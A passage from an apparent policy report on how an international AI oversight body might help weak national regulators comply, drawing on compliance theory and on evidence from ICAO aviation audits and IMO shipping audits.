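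An IAIO agreement would probably contain all three kinds of problem. A common format for reporting training runs is mostly a matter of coordination, so clear instructions and a little staff training might be enough. Safety testing looks more like a stag hunt, so a state would need reassurance that others were testing too. The ban on unlicensed training is the hard part, because a leading power that broke it might get ahead of its rival, and a small host country that turned a customer away would lose the rent to a neighbour with laxer inspectors.

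Recent work on agreements between rival powers mostly treats AI as an enforcement problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes verification and enforcement as central to reducing the chance that adversaries defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable agreement would be the one under which defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning the race. Both papers are concerned with states that choose to defect, and a training programme for weak regulators would do little to prevent that.

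The same rule can also be deep for one state and shallow for another. Raustiala notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires many states only to continue not building nuclear weapons. Likewise, a country without a large data centre would comply with an AI licensing rule by doing nothing. If 150 states joined the agreement and the 20 that hosted large clusters all ignored the rule, the compliance rate would still be 87%. An IAIO would therefore have to judge its rules, and its help, by what happened in those 20 states.

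Governments have not yet agreed to anything close to a licensing rule. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government in November, opens by reaffirming a shared interest in AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available, and a government can affirm that interest without changing anything it does.

Chayes and Chayes would see such statements as a possible first step, like the 1985 ozone convention. Downs and colleagues would expect penalties to become necessary as the duties grew. They doubt that the ozone agreement was deep, since most of the cuts came before governments ratified the protocol. They also suggest that a regime might cooperate more deeply by admitting only states that would rarely need to break its rules. A willing state with two officials might not qualify, so the IAIO's offer of help is partly an attempt to have both deep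 cooperation and wide membership.

### A donor who cannot tell refusal from error

Urpelainen (2010), in *Enforcement and capacity building in international cooperation*, combined the two schools in a game-theoretic model. A wealthy donor offers a poor state foreign aid in return for carrying out a policy. The poor state wants the aid, but it may decide not to do the work, or it may try and fail because its capacity is limited. When the policy fails, the donor does not know which happened.

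The donor's willingness to build capacity depends on how it can respond when the poor state fails to comply. If it responds by suspending cooperation, both players want the poor state to have more capacity, because suspension hurts them both. If it can demand compensation instead, the poor state bears the losses from its mistakes, so the donor builds capacity only when there would otherwise be no cooperation.

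Suppose, to use invented figures, that each failure and the suspension that follows cost the donor $10 million in lost benefits, and that a poor state that is trying to comply fails in 40% of years. The donor's expected loss is $4 million a year. Training that cut the failure rate to 5% would reduce that loss to $0.5 million, so the donor would gain from any such training that cost less than $3.5 million a year. The poor state would gain too, because it would lose its aid less often.

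Now suppose that the poor state must pay the donor $10 million after each failure. The donor no longer loses anything when the policy fails, so it has no financial reason to pay for training. The poor state expects to pay $4 million a year. If the aid is worth only $3 million to the state and the donor cannot offer more, the state will refuse the deal. The donor has to build the state's capacity only in this case, because the state will not take part until its expected payments fall.

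The trade exclusion in the IAIO proposal is closer to suspension than to compensation, because the certified states would also lose some trade and influence. If the excluded country had only two million people, those losses might be too small to prompt much generosity. Governments would have more reason to help a country where their own companies had built large data centres. Urpelainen considers only one donor, but here there would be many possible donors, and each might wait for another to pay.

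### How help changes the meaning of failure

Better capacity also makes it easier to tell which states are unwilling. Suppose that four in five states are willing to enforce an AI rule, that willing states succeed 60% of the time, and that unwilling states always fail. If an auditor finds that a state has failed, the chance that it was unwilling is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 38%. Most of the states that fail are trying to comply, so a government that punished every failure would usually be punishing a willing state.

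Suppose help then raises a willing state's chance of success to 95%. Among 100 states, the number of willing ones that fail drops from 32 to 4, while the 20 unwilling ones still fail. The chance that a failing state was unwilling is now 20/24, or about 83%. Failure is therefore stronger evidence of unwillingness, and penalties for it are fairer. This example illustrates the donor's problem and is not Urpelainen's calculation.

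A cheaper option would be to wait for more evidence. Downs observes that when violations are uncertain, states can avoid mistaken retaliation by demanding more proof before they punish. In the invented example, three failures in a row would imply about an 80% chance that a state is unwilling, making them nearly as informative as one failure after help. But that figure holds only if a willing state's failures are independent of one another. A state that has no engineer this year will probably have none next year, so its repeated failures would be much weaker evidence of its intentions.

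The calculation also assumes that help does not change any state's willingness to comply. If 20 of the 80 willing states stopped trying because failure brought in aid, help would reduce the number of failures from 52 to only 43, instead of to 24.

Unwilling states could also use the help to fool the auditor. Suppose that half of them learn to present convincing laws, procedures and organisation charts. The auditor would then count ten unwilling states as successes. Most of the states penalised would still be unwilling ones, but half of the unwilling states would escape penalties.

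### Organisations that look right and do not work

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that this kind of deception is common and often not deliberate. They call it isomorphic mimicry, and compare it to the scarlet kingsnake, a harmless snake with the coloured bands of a venomous coral snake. A public organisation can win money and approval by getting results or by resembling organisations that do. Where donors reward reforms for matching international best practice, resemblance is often easier.

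Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100, yet raters found that the country had the largest gap between law and practice. In 2013, newspapers reported that Britain was cancelling a large loan to Uganda because of corruption. Mozambique's system of public financial management was among the highest rated in Africa, but it earned a B for what was on the books and a C for what happened in practice. Officials there complained that the new systems needed management skills they did not have.

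An AI agency could easily end up the same way, with capacity only on paper. A market-access condition could make this worse, because states would have a strong incentive to imitate a working agency to get a certificate that let them trade in chips. *Building State Capability* compares post offices' policies on returning misaddressed letters with what they do in practice. An IAIO could run a similar test by sending a regulator a licence application with an obvious omission and seeing whether anyone noticed.

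Andrews and colleagues propose problem-driven iterative adaptation. Local officials choose a problem that matters to them, get permission to try unusual solutions, learn from the results and try again. Organisations then form around what has worked, and other officials can adopt it. They also warn that giving a weak organisation too much to do too early can cause its existing capability to collapse. In the invented country, the two officials might first try to find out who is renting the chips this month. They could ask the grid operator, then customs, then the data centre's bank, and write a procedure once one of these had provided an answer. Testing models could wait or be left to the IAIO's monitoring service.

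The evidence for this diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for the proposed remedy. *Building State Capability* finds that capability had been declining since 1996 in 57 of 77 weak and middling states, despite decades of aid. That is a poor result for conventional assistance, but it does not show what would have happened without aid or that the proposed method would do better, and the book itself says the method is no silver bullet. The method also fits awkwardly with certification, since assessors may mark down a regulator that works in an unfamiliar way. Trial and error is acceptable when two officials are learning to trace a customer, but not when they are learning to guard a developer's secrets.

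### What the theories predict

These arguments lead to different expectations about what happens when outsiders help a regulator:

- If incapacity is the main cause of breaches, help should improve compliance even without a penalty, and failures should be most common in poor states and on technically difficult tasks.
- If unwillingness is the main cause, capable states should also break rules that are expensive to obey, and help alone should change little.
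- If help makes failure more informative, help and penalties together should achieve more than either does separately. Jonas Tallberg's study of the European Union bears on this.
- If donors respond to their own losses, they should give most help where a state's failure or exclusion would cost them most.
- If aid rewards failure, states that receive it after a bad audit should be slow to repair their faults, especially when the aid has no end date.
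- If mimicry is common, scores for laws and organisation, which ICAO's audits record separately from some other parts of oversight, should rise faster than the number of inspections, decisions and penalties.

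## Aviation: what ICAO's audits and assistance have achieved

ICAO has audited states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999, and it helps many of those that do badly. Its records are a good place to check the theories' predictions about help, penalties and capacity that exists only on paper. ICAO did not leave a comparison group of weak states without help, so the records are not an experiment. Most of the figures also come from ICAO itself.

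### From audit to repair

ICAO audits government authorities, not airlines. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors work through a standard list of questions. The 2020 edition of the list had 790, on subjects ranging from pilots' licences to search and rescue. The state has to supply evidence for its answers. If the evidence is inadequate, ICAO issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". ICAO leaves out questions that do not apply, such as those about aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft.

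The state's *effective implementation score* is the share of applicable questions with satisfactory answers:

effective implementation (%) = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A state with satisfactory answers to 420 of 700 applicable questions scores 60%, which ICAO's global safety plan used to treat as the threshold for effective oversight. All questions count equally, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a missing procedure for suspending an unsafe airline. ICAO also calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most for safety.

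Each question belongs to one of eight *critical elements*, which ICAO regards as the building blocks of safety oversight:

1. Legislation: an aviation law that lets officials enforce the rules and gives them access to aircraft, premises and records
2. Regulations: detailed national rules that match ICAO's standards
3. State system: an authority with defined duties and enough staff and money
4. Qualified staff: minimum qualifications and regular training for technical personnel
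5. Guidance and tools: manuals, equipment, transport and safety information for inspectors
6. Licensing and certification: checks on people and companies before they may operate
7. Surveillance: planned inspections to confirm that licence holders still meet the rules
8. Resolution of safety issues: making sure that someone repairs the faults, with penalties if necessary

The first five elements set up a regulator, and the last three are its enforcement work. The two AI officials in the invented country would lose points under the first element, because they have no right to enter the data centre.

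After the audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan and may receive help in carrying it out. Its score rises only when ICAO has verified the corrections. ICAO can verify some of them, mainly changes to laws, regulations, policies and procedures, by checking documents from its headquarters. To get credit for others, such as inspecting its airlines, the state usually has to wait for ICAO to send a team on a "coordinated validation mission".

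Auditors may also report a *significant safety concern*, which means that the state's oversight is too weak to ensure its aviation industry applies ICAO's standards. It does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or airport is unsafe.

### Who gives the help and who pays for it

In December 2014 ICAO launched No Country Left Behind, an initiative to help states implement ICAO's standards. ICAO has since made it a formal goal of its strategic plan for 2026 to 2050. Most of the direct help comes through its regional offices, whose staff visit national authorities, run courses and arrange for other governments to lend experts.

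*Assessment of Member States' Needs and Expectations* (Farice and Leon, 2023) surveyed 158 member states for ICAO's internal oversight office. Training courses were the most common form of help, reported by 76%, followed by missions to help states prepare for an audit or deal with its results, at 63%. Among the states that had received help, 78% were highly or moderately satisfied. That is weak evidence that the help worked, since a government has little reason to complain about a free course. Even so, states rated ICAO's assistance below its standards and audits. Some pointed out that ICAO relied on consultants who were no longer available for advice after their contracts ended.

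ICAO distinguishes between *technical assistance*, which it funds from its own budget or from donations, and *technical cooperation*, for which the recipient pays the full cost. Nearly all the money is in technical cooperation. *Report on the Evaluation of ICAO's Project Cycle Management* (Farice, 2026) puts the 2024 programme at about $77.5 million, of which recipients (governments and other bodies) paid 99%. The Americas accounted for $63.1 million across 47 projects and Africa for $3.1 million across 39, an average of about $1.3 million per project in the Americas and $80,000 in Africa.

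African states have the lowest audit scores on enforcement, so the money did not go where oversight was weakest. Some of the expensive projects probably included equipment, which ICAO also buys for states, and a cheap project may still train inspectors well. But a service that charges the full cost will mostly serve governments that can pay. If an IAIO charged the full cost of its secondees, few of the countries that most needed secondees would hire them.

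A small state can also delegate part of its oversight to another state or to a *regional safety oversight organisation*, which several states share. This is the closest aviation comes to the IAIO's proposed monitoring service. ICAO insists that the delegating state remains responsible for safety and needs enough staff to deal with the other body and use the information it provides. ICAO suggests that a state delegating every accident investigation could manage with an investigation authority of one to three people.

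The invented country's AI office is already that size, so delegation could suit it well. Its officials would still have to notice if the IAIO's monitors were doing poor work. Aviation authorities often struggle with this, and a large minority of states have no effective process for checking the tasks they delegate.

Regional help can also keep a small authority from trying to fix everything at once. Farice and Leon describe a programme for North America, Central America and the Caribbean that directs each state to the most critical faults found in its audit. A participant from a group of six states that already coordinated their work praised the programme for showing officials which problems to tackle first.

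### How an audit can cost an airline its market

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or close an airport to a foreign airline, but its member states can, and two large markets, the United States and the European Union, do so systematically. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe both systems in their chapter on ICAO in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses foreign authorities against ICAO's standards, and puts those that comply in Category 1 and the others in Category 2. The EU keeps a list of airlines that may not fly there, which sometimes includes every airline a particular country has certified.

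The American restriction is the milder of the two. In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA also gave the Mexican authority technical help, and restored Mexico to Category 1 in September 2023.

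The European list can hurt an airline's reputation as well as shut it out of airports. In a European Commission survey published in June 2026, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline, according to Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*. The effect on actual bookings may be smaller, since only 12% said they checked the list before flying.

These restrictions resemble the IAIO's market-access condition, except that each government decides for itself whether to apply them. An airline banned from Paris may therefore still be allowed to fly to Dubai.

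### Kyrgyzstan's twenty years on the blacklist

Kyrgyzstan is an example of how a poor state can take years to fix its deficiencies even when it faces a penalty and receives help. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, on its first list. *Will we ever see Kyrgyzstan's airlines back in EU skies?* (Pannier, 2025) quotes the country's aviation chief, who said in 2012 that the ban continued because the airlines' fleets did not meet international obligations, the law did not meet accepted requirements, and inspectors were too few and poorly paid.

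An ICAO audit in 2016 found two significant safety concerns, one in personnel licensing and one in aircraft operations. Ten years of the European ban had not been enough to produce an adequate regulator.

The assistance project began in February 2017. Uniting Aviation's *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns*, which gives ICAO's account, reports 11 missions to the country by May 2019. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts to train staff on site and review the inspectors' handbooks, while training schools in France, Britain and Singapore offered free places. Fifteen inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training. ICAO also lobbied the country's leaders, and its Council President told them that correcting the problems would need high-level political will.

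The government changed its aviation laws, gave the authority more money and let it recruit new inspectors. ICAO declared both concerns resolved in 2019. The score in licensing and aircraft operations had risen from 65% to around 72%, a fairly small gain for more than two years of unusually intensive help. ICAO could still close its two most urgent findings because a state can fix a critical fault without answering many more audit questions correctly.

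The EU, however, kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines. In November 2019 the head of Kyrgyz aviation said that the plan for leaving the blacklist was 96% complete, but only nine of the country's 32 aircraft were flying, according to a news report that month. In 2025 the European Commission carried out what a Kyrgyz official called its first audit of the country, and the government hired the former head of Kazakhstan's aviation authority as a consultant. The EU removed the airlines from its blacklist in June 2026, 20 years after banning them and seven years after ICAO closed its concerns.

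The case supports both theories of compliance. The shortage of inspectors was a lack of capacity that foreign trainers could help reduce. But the government had set the inspectors' pay and the authority's budget, so part of the shortage was its own choice, as Downs would expect. The ban gave successive governments a reason to keep applying, even though passengers could still reach Europe through Turkey or the United Arab Emirates and Kyrgyz airlines could still fly to other parts of Asia. The ban may also have slowed the repairs by depriving the industry of income, as the IAIO's trade exclusion might.

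Kazakhstan followed a similar course more quickly. ICAO found two significant safety concerns there in 2009, and experts from Portugal, Turkey, Singapore and Ukraine later helped with training. The EU, which had banned every Kazakh airline but one in 2009, cleared them all in 2016 after what its transport commissioner called years of work and European technical assistance. But Pannier reports that several Kazakh airlines later returned to the blacklist or came under closer monitoring, and that the EU did not lift the last restrictions until May 2024.

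Mexico needed only 28 months, but it had a much larger aviation industry and a lot of American business to lose. In all three countries a restriction and assistance overlapped, which fits the prediction that the two work better together. Three successes cannot establish that prediction, because they leave out countries that received both and are still on a list.

### Laws and staffing improved more than enforcement

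ICAO has compared scores from 2014 and 2024 for 159 of its 193 member states. The average rose from 62.47% to 68.67%, or by about six points in ten years. The gains were uneven:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | 4.4 |
| Regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 9.1 |
| State system | 60.8 | 72.6 | 11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 14.7 |
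| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | 7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | 4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | 2.0 |

The five elements that set up a regulator gained 9.6 points on average, and the three enforcement elements gained 3.7. Andrews and colleagues' account of mimicry would predict this pattern.

The gap may have a more innocent explanation. Enforcement might be a few years behind because a state has to pass a law and hire inspectors before it can inspect anything, but ICAO had already been auditing states for 15 years by 2014. The enforcement elements might also have had less room to improve, but this cannot explain why resolving safety issues, which had the second-lowest score in 2014, gained the least. Finally, the scoring might favour paperwork, because ICAO can confirm a new regulation from its headquarters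 but usually has to send a team to confirm an inspection programme. The scores could then show a gap even if real enforcement had kept pace.

The scores are also an imperfect test of mimicry. The set-up elements include staff training, and better training may make a regulator more capable. The enforcement elements partly measure paperwork, since they require documented procedures for inspections and penalties. Counting airlines inspected, faults repaired and licences suspended would be a better test.

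Some of ICAO's other findings point more directly to capacity that exists only on paper. In air navigation, its auditors often found technical guidance that mirrored the audit questions instead of explaining what inspectors should check and how. Such guidance might satisfy an auditor, but it would be of little use to an inspector in a control tower. ICAO also found that 35% of states that had adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere had no comprehensive process for updating them when ICAO's standards changed. A state that copied its AI rules from a neighbour would need such a process even more.

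About 40% of states had no procedures for escalating penalties against airlines that failed to repair faults in time, and almost 60% had no process for acting against airports that failed to do so. Retaining staff is another persistent problem. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays more. It calls the shortage of personnel the main obstacle to effective oversight.

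The African results are more encouraging. In Eastern and Southern Africa, the score for surveillance rose from 33.7% to 46.4%, and the score for resolving safety issues rose from 24.0% to 37.6%. The surveillance score also rose by 14 points in Western and Central Africa. Enforcement can therefore improve in poor regions, though more slowly than organisation and staffing, which gained more than 26 points in both. These states started from very low scores, so they had the most room to improve.

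By contrast, in the region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the score for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0% to 56.6%, and all three enforcement scores fell slightly in South America. ICAO's projects spent most of their money in the Americas in 2024. One year of spending cannot explain a ten-year decline, but these figures show little sign that larger budgets led to better enforcement.

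### How a weak enforcer can pass

A single average can hide a failure to enforce. Suppose a state's audit has 700 applicable questions, 450 about setting up the regulator and 250 about enforcement. At first, half of the set-up answers and 40% of the enforcement answers are satisfactory. The state then has 225 + 100 = 325 satisfactory answers, a score of 46%.

Foreign experts then help the state write regulations, draft manuals and train staff. The share of satisfactory set-up answers rises to 80%, while the share for enforcement stays at 40%. The state now has 360 + 100 = 460 satisfactory answers, a score of 66%. It has passed the 60% threshold, although it is no better than before at inspecting airlines or making them repair faults.

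With the same division of questions, a state with perfect laws, staff and manuals but no enforcement would score 450/700, or 64%. The real division varies by state, but the problem exists wherever enough of the questions are about set-up.

ICAO has partly solved this by calculating a separate implementation score from the three enforcement elements. In the example, that score would be 40% both before and after the help. An IAIO could go further and require a minimum enforcement score for certification, so that a state could not make up for missing inspections with better manuals. States would then have more reason to ask for help with inspections, which are harder to teach in a classroom.

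### Scores that rise before an audit and fall after it

If assistance and audits build lasting capacity, scores should mostly rise from one audit to the next. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits and found that the score had risen in 50 cases, by 20.76 points on average, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15.34. Across all 89 pairs, the average change was a gain of 4.94 points. ICAO takes this gain as a sign that auditing improves oversight, but the score changed by 15 points or more in 47 of the 89 cases, and 21 of those changes were falls.

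A well-run authority should not lose 15 points unless something has gone badly wrong, such as the departure of its experienced staff. Some of the change in scores may come from the audits themselves. ICAO occasionally revises its questions and recalculates the scores. Also, a state that fails one part of a question with several parts fails the whole question.

Preparation is another likely cause. Officials told Farice and Leon that states treated the audit as an exam and typically spent at least a year getting ready for it. A representative of one regional organisation said that money and political support were plentiful during this period, but that afterwards states "go back to their old habits". Others also admitted that the preparations did not last.

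Long gaps between audits make it easier for states to slip back. Some states had waited seven years or more, and one official in the Americas said the last audit had been over 12 years earlier. ICAO conducted about 40 audits between 2022 and 2024, some covering only part of the questions. At that rate, it would take more than 14 years to reach all 193 members. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024, many lent by governments for short periods. States also asked to postpone ten of its planned activities in those three years.

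Low scores can mislead too. One European state told Farice and Leon that it followed EU rules but lacked the staff to enter all the information into ICAO's system. The two AI officials could easily end up in the same position. If they spent a week uploading documents for the IAIO, nobody would visit the data centre that week.

These swings would cause more trouble in a scheme that tied certificates to a score. If AI audits were as unstable as aviation audits, a state near the threshold might gain access to chips after one audit and lose it after the next, even though its supervision had barely changed. Frequent small checks at short notice would give a steadier picture and leave states less time to rehearse. Most of the people Farice and Leon consulted wanted a similar arrangement for aviation, with a full audit every five years and partial follow-ups every one to three. States might be less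 willing to accept short-notice visits for AI, because inspectors would be asking about valuable secrets.

### ICAO's claims of success

ICAO (2019) reported that 43 states with scores below 60% at the start of No Country Left Behind had since passed that threshold. This is the most impressive figure in its account of the initiative and may well include many real improvements. But ICAO did not compare these states with similar ones that received less help, or report how many states had fallen below 60% in the same period. When scores often move by 15 points between audits, some states chosen for their low scores would have passed the next time anyway.

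The certificates that ICAO's Council President awards for progress also suggest that scores can rise sharply without much aid. To qualify, a state had to improve its score by at least 15%, reach 60% overall and have no unresolved significant safety concern. The winners included Austria, Finland, Italy and Qatar, which could all afford to fix their own shortcomings and may have needed only the prospect of an audit to do so.

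ICAO also stated that the average safety score had risen by 9.4% since the initiative began, reaching 68.0% in June 2019. The 2014 average was 62.47%, so the 9.4% is probably relative growth, or a gain of about six percentage points. By the end of 2024 the average was 68.67%, so if the figures are comparable, nearly all of the decade's progress came in its first half. The pandemic disrupted audits and cut the industry's income, which may explain some of the slowdown. States may also have fixed the easiest problems first.

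The averages leave out some of the hardest cases. By the end of 2024 ICAO had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and it had audited Afghanistan and Iraq only by reviewing documents. The comparison between 2014 and 2024 omits 34 member states. An AI body would have the same difficulty with any country too dangerous for inspectors to visit, and a firm that wanted to avoid supervision might choose such a country for that reason.

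ICAO's main evidence that higher audit scores make flying safer is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. It compares the actual number with a projection that takes the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 and applies it to the growing volume of traffic. Since 1999, actual accidents have been well below the projection. ICAO attributes part of the improvement to better technology and other safety measures, and the chart cannot separate their effects from those of the audits. It also does not show whether states that improved their scores had fewer accidents than states that did not.

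ICAO also noted in 2019 that Africa had no fatalities in 2016 and 2017 and that its average accident rate had fallen by 40% from the previous three years. Fatal accidents are so rare that two years without deaths may be largely due to chance. A better test would compare states' accident rates before and after their scores changed, adjusting for aircraft age and traffic volume, but it would need many years of data. Such a test would be even harder for AI, because regulators hope to prevent disasters that have not yet happened, so there is no existing accident rate to reduce.

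Farice found that almost none of ICAO's projects included a formal evaluation, although ICAO had adopted a policy on evaluations in 2021. In most projects, ICAO counted activities such as meetings and courses, did little to measure results, and made only minimal plans for what would happen after the helpers left. Farice examined how ICAO manages its projects, not whether each one succeeded, so some may have worked well without anyone recording it.

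One training project measured its results better. Its staff listed the skills the course was meant to teach, tested participants' knowledge at the end, and then asked supervisors whether the participants' work had changed. An IAIO could do the same with its first group of inspectors at little cost, and could check a year later how many still worked for the regulator.

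## Shipping: what IMO's audits and assistance have achieved

Shipping is a harder test of international help than aviation, because a shipowner can largely choose which country regulates the ship. IMO, like ICAO, audits governments and assists those that fall short. It publishes far less than ICAO about individual states, but it asks each state to explain its failures, so its records contain evidence about causes that is missing from ICAO's scores.

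### Flag states, port states and coastal states

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it. That country, the *flag state*, must make sure the ship is sound and properly crewed, and must investigate serious accidents. A *port state* may inspect the foreign ships that call at its harbours, and must provide somewhere for them to discharge waste. A *coastal state*'s duties in the waters off its shores include search and rescue, navigation aids and spill response. Most countries with a coastline have all three roles.

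When a ship gets into trouble, the country that deals with the consequences is often not the one that supervised it. IMO's *Report of the Technical Cooperation Committee on Its Seventy-Fifth Session* (2025) describes the loss of the MSC ELSA3, a container ship registered in Liberia, which sank about 13 nautical miles off the Indian state of Kerala in May 2025. The Indian Coast Guard rescued all 24 people on board, and the sinking threatened India's coastline. It is not evidence that Liberia had neglected its duties, but when a flag state does neglect them, much of the harm is likely to fall on other countries.

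Shipowners can register their ships in a foreign country. A Greek company, for example, can register a tanker in Liberia or Panama and never send it there. Registers that accept foreign owners are known as *flags of convenience*. Owners use them for low taxes, quick paperwork and freedom to hire crews from anywhere, and some also hope for lenient inspections. Because the register earns fees from every ship, a government that tightens its rules may lose customers to a laxer one. It therefore has a reason not to enforce the rules even if it can afford inspectors.

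A company that rents AI chips is even freer than a shipowner to choose which country regulates it. It can start its next training run in another country, whereas a shipowner who changes flag keeps the same ship, which port inspectors can still board.

### How IMO audits a government

IMO's audits were voluntary at first and became mandatory in 2016. Auditors check each state against a single code that covers its laws, staff, enforcement and delegated inspections as a flag, port and coastal state. Under the current rules, which IMO (2025) adopted in December, governments nominate auditors and IMO's Secretary-General picks each team, whose members must act independently of their own governments. The audited state must agree to the team. This protects it from auditors nominated by a hostile rival but could also let it avoid demanding ones.

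Auditors are hard to recruit. By June 2025 IMO had trained 1,866 people to carry out audits or prepare for them, but governments had nominated few of the trained auditors to serve. A small maritime authority may not want to lend out one of its few experts. An IAIO that borrowed testers from national AI institutes would probably have the same trouble.

The auditors record a *finding* when they have objective evidence that a state is breaking a mandatory requirement, and an *observation* when the requirement is optional. The state then writes a corrective action plan, which it should carry out within three years. IMO later checks the corrections by examining documents or sending auditors back.

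Only the audited state, the auditors and the Secretary-General see an audit's interim report and records. Other governments receive the final report, corrective action plan and follow-up results, but the public sees these only if the state gave permission before the audit. ICAO, by contrast, publishes states' scores. IMO's new rules add a public chart of how fully each state implements the code, which could give cargo owners and insurers a rough way to compare flag states.

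IMO reports that it audited 168 member states, or 94% of its membership, in the first mandatory cycle. *IMO Council, 137th Session* (2026), a record of the July meeting by the ship managers' association InterManager, instead lists 165 of the 176 member states and three associate members, which leaves eleven member states unaudited. These figures don't show how many states corrected their faults. At the July meeting, the Council was still asking states to report progress on their plans and to send the evidence needed for follow-up.

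### Lighter audits for states with good paperwork

The second audit cycle starts in July 2027 and may last up to nine years. States will upload their laws, answers to a questionnaire and progress in fixing shortcomings to an online platform. IMO will use this information to decide when to audit each state and what to examine.

Risk will only slightly affect the order of audits under IMO's new system, although IMO describes the system as risk-based. IMO will first group states by the date of their last audit, with each group small enough to audit in two years. Within each group, the states with the most unresolved issues will go first. A badly run authority that IMO audited in 2025 will therefore wait behind well-run ones that it audited in 2016.

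Risk will have more effect on how thorough an audit is. A state can have a *limited on-site audit*, in which the auditors skip some subjects, if the average of three indicators is at least 70%:

- the share of its treaty obligations for which its information indicates compliance
- the share of corrective actions from the last audit that it has completed
- the share of its questionnaire answers that indicate compliance

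Suppose a state scores 95% on obligations and 90% on the questionnaire but has completed only 25% of its repairs. Its average is (95 + 90 + 25) ÷ 3 = 70%, so it qualifies for the lighter scheme. Auditors must still cover any subject with an outstanding finding and examine the state's general legal and administrative arrangements. But if they find an unexpected problem elsewhere, they need the state's agreement to widen a limited audit. Using the lowest of the three indicators instead of the average would exclude such a state from the scheme.

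A state will also get at least 18 months' notice of its audit. The aviation audits suggest that many authorities would use that time to prepare, then let their performance slip after the audit. Continuous reporting could reveal this sooner if IMO has enough staff to check what states upload.

### What states say went wrong

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from IMO's *Analysis of Consolidated Audit Summary Reports* (2018), which covers the first 18 mandatory audits. The auditors made 267 findings, nearly 15 per state, and 21 observations. Flag state duties accounted for 43% of the total, port duties for 14% and coastal duties for 12%. The rest concerned general matters such as legislation and record-keeping.

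The audited states named 748 root causes, or about 2.6 for each finding or observation. IMO sorted them into four areas: legislation, policies and procedures, management, and practical implementation. The leading areas varied by treaty:

| Treaty subject | Causes named | Two largest areas |
|---|---:|---|
| Safety of life at sea | 371 | Management 32%, policies and procedures 29% |
| Pollution from ships | 217 | Legislation 33%, policies and procedures 33% |
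| Seafarers' training | 95 | Management 42%, policies and procedures 34% |

The "management" area covers states that misunderstood a requirement, states whose ministries did not coordinate, and states that lacked staff or money. Shortages of staff and money, taken together, were the most common cause in this area. IMO gives no separate percentage for any of these causes, although they need different remedies. A letter of explanation may be enough to correct a misunderstanding, but a shortage of inspectors requires a permanent budget.

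Law-drafting was a persistent weakness. Auditors noted 24 instances in which a state had too few people to draft laws and carry out its other duties, 23 in which it had not passed the necessary laws, and 20 in which it had no legal basis for enforcing them. IMO's method of updating treaties, *tacit acceptance*, adds to the difficulty. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object, so IMO need not wait for every parliament to ratify it. But states may still have to amend their national laws, and many did so late. Such states would quickly fall behind if an IAIO revised its computing thresholds every few months, unless their laws let a minister adopt each new threshold by decree.

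Missing procedures look like the easiest fault to repair, because an experienced adviser could help an office write instructions for its surveyors within weeks. But states that cite a "lack of policies" are often restating the fault without explaining why nobody had written the policies. The auditors' most frequent complaint about implementation was that states had not issued laws and guidance to put their policies into effect, and the states' most frequent explanations included a lack of laws and a lack of policies.

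### Why the stated causes favour "cannot" over "will not"

A government reporting why it failed to enforce a rule is unlikely to say that it did not want to, and IMO's four areas do not include unwillingness. Auditors often found that penalties were too small to discourage violations. A legislature can raise a fine without hiring anyone, but a government that wants to keep shipowners on its register has a reason to leave the fine low. It could truthfully report the cause as a gap in its legislation, and the analysis would count the case as weak capacity.

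Some of the most widespread failures also involved tasks that take little technical skill. Among the 18 states, one of the most common problems was failing to send IMO information, such as the texts of national laws and the reports that treaties require. If lack of expertise explained most breaches, states should have struggled mainly with harder work, such as investigating accidents. This suggests that technical training would leave part of the problem unsolved. It does not establish bad faith, since a very small office might neglect its reports because everyone is busy inspecting ships.

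Comparing rich and poor states would help to separate the two explanations. If both had low fines and failed to send reports, poverty could not be the main cause. Governments can make this comparison because they receive one another's final reports, but outsiders cannot because IMO's summaries are anonymous.

The pattern has been fairly stable. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* covers 82 audits between 2016 and 2022, in which the five areas with the most recurrent faults were implementation, enforcement, improvement, delegation and legislation. The top five in the first 18 audits were the same areas, except with strategy instead of improvement. The 82 audits probably include those 18, and the rest were mostly other states' first mandatory audits. The results therefore show that the same faults are common around the world, not that particular states failed to repair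 them.

### What the help consists of and who pays

IMO helps states mainly through its Integrated Technical Cooperation Programme, which pays for courses, expert visits, fellowships and regional meetings. IMO's *Technical Cooperation Committee (TC), 73rd session, 16-19 October 2023* (2023) put the cost of the programme for 2024 and 2025 at $28.4 million. IMO's own fund could cover 47% of that, and it had to raise the rest from donors. IMO also runs separate long-term projects, mostly on themes chosen by donors.

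This differs from ICAO's technical cooperation, which recipients pay for. Donor money gives poor countries help they could not afford, but it also lets donors choose the subject. The Nautical Institute's *Global Maritime Capacity Building* (2026) lists pledges to long-term projects in 2025: $6.3 million for climate action, $5.3 million for security, $2.3 million for gender programmes and about $300,000 for safety.

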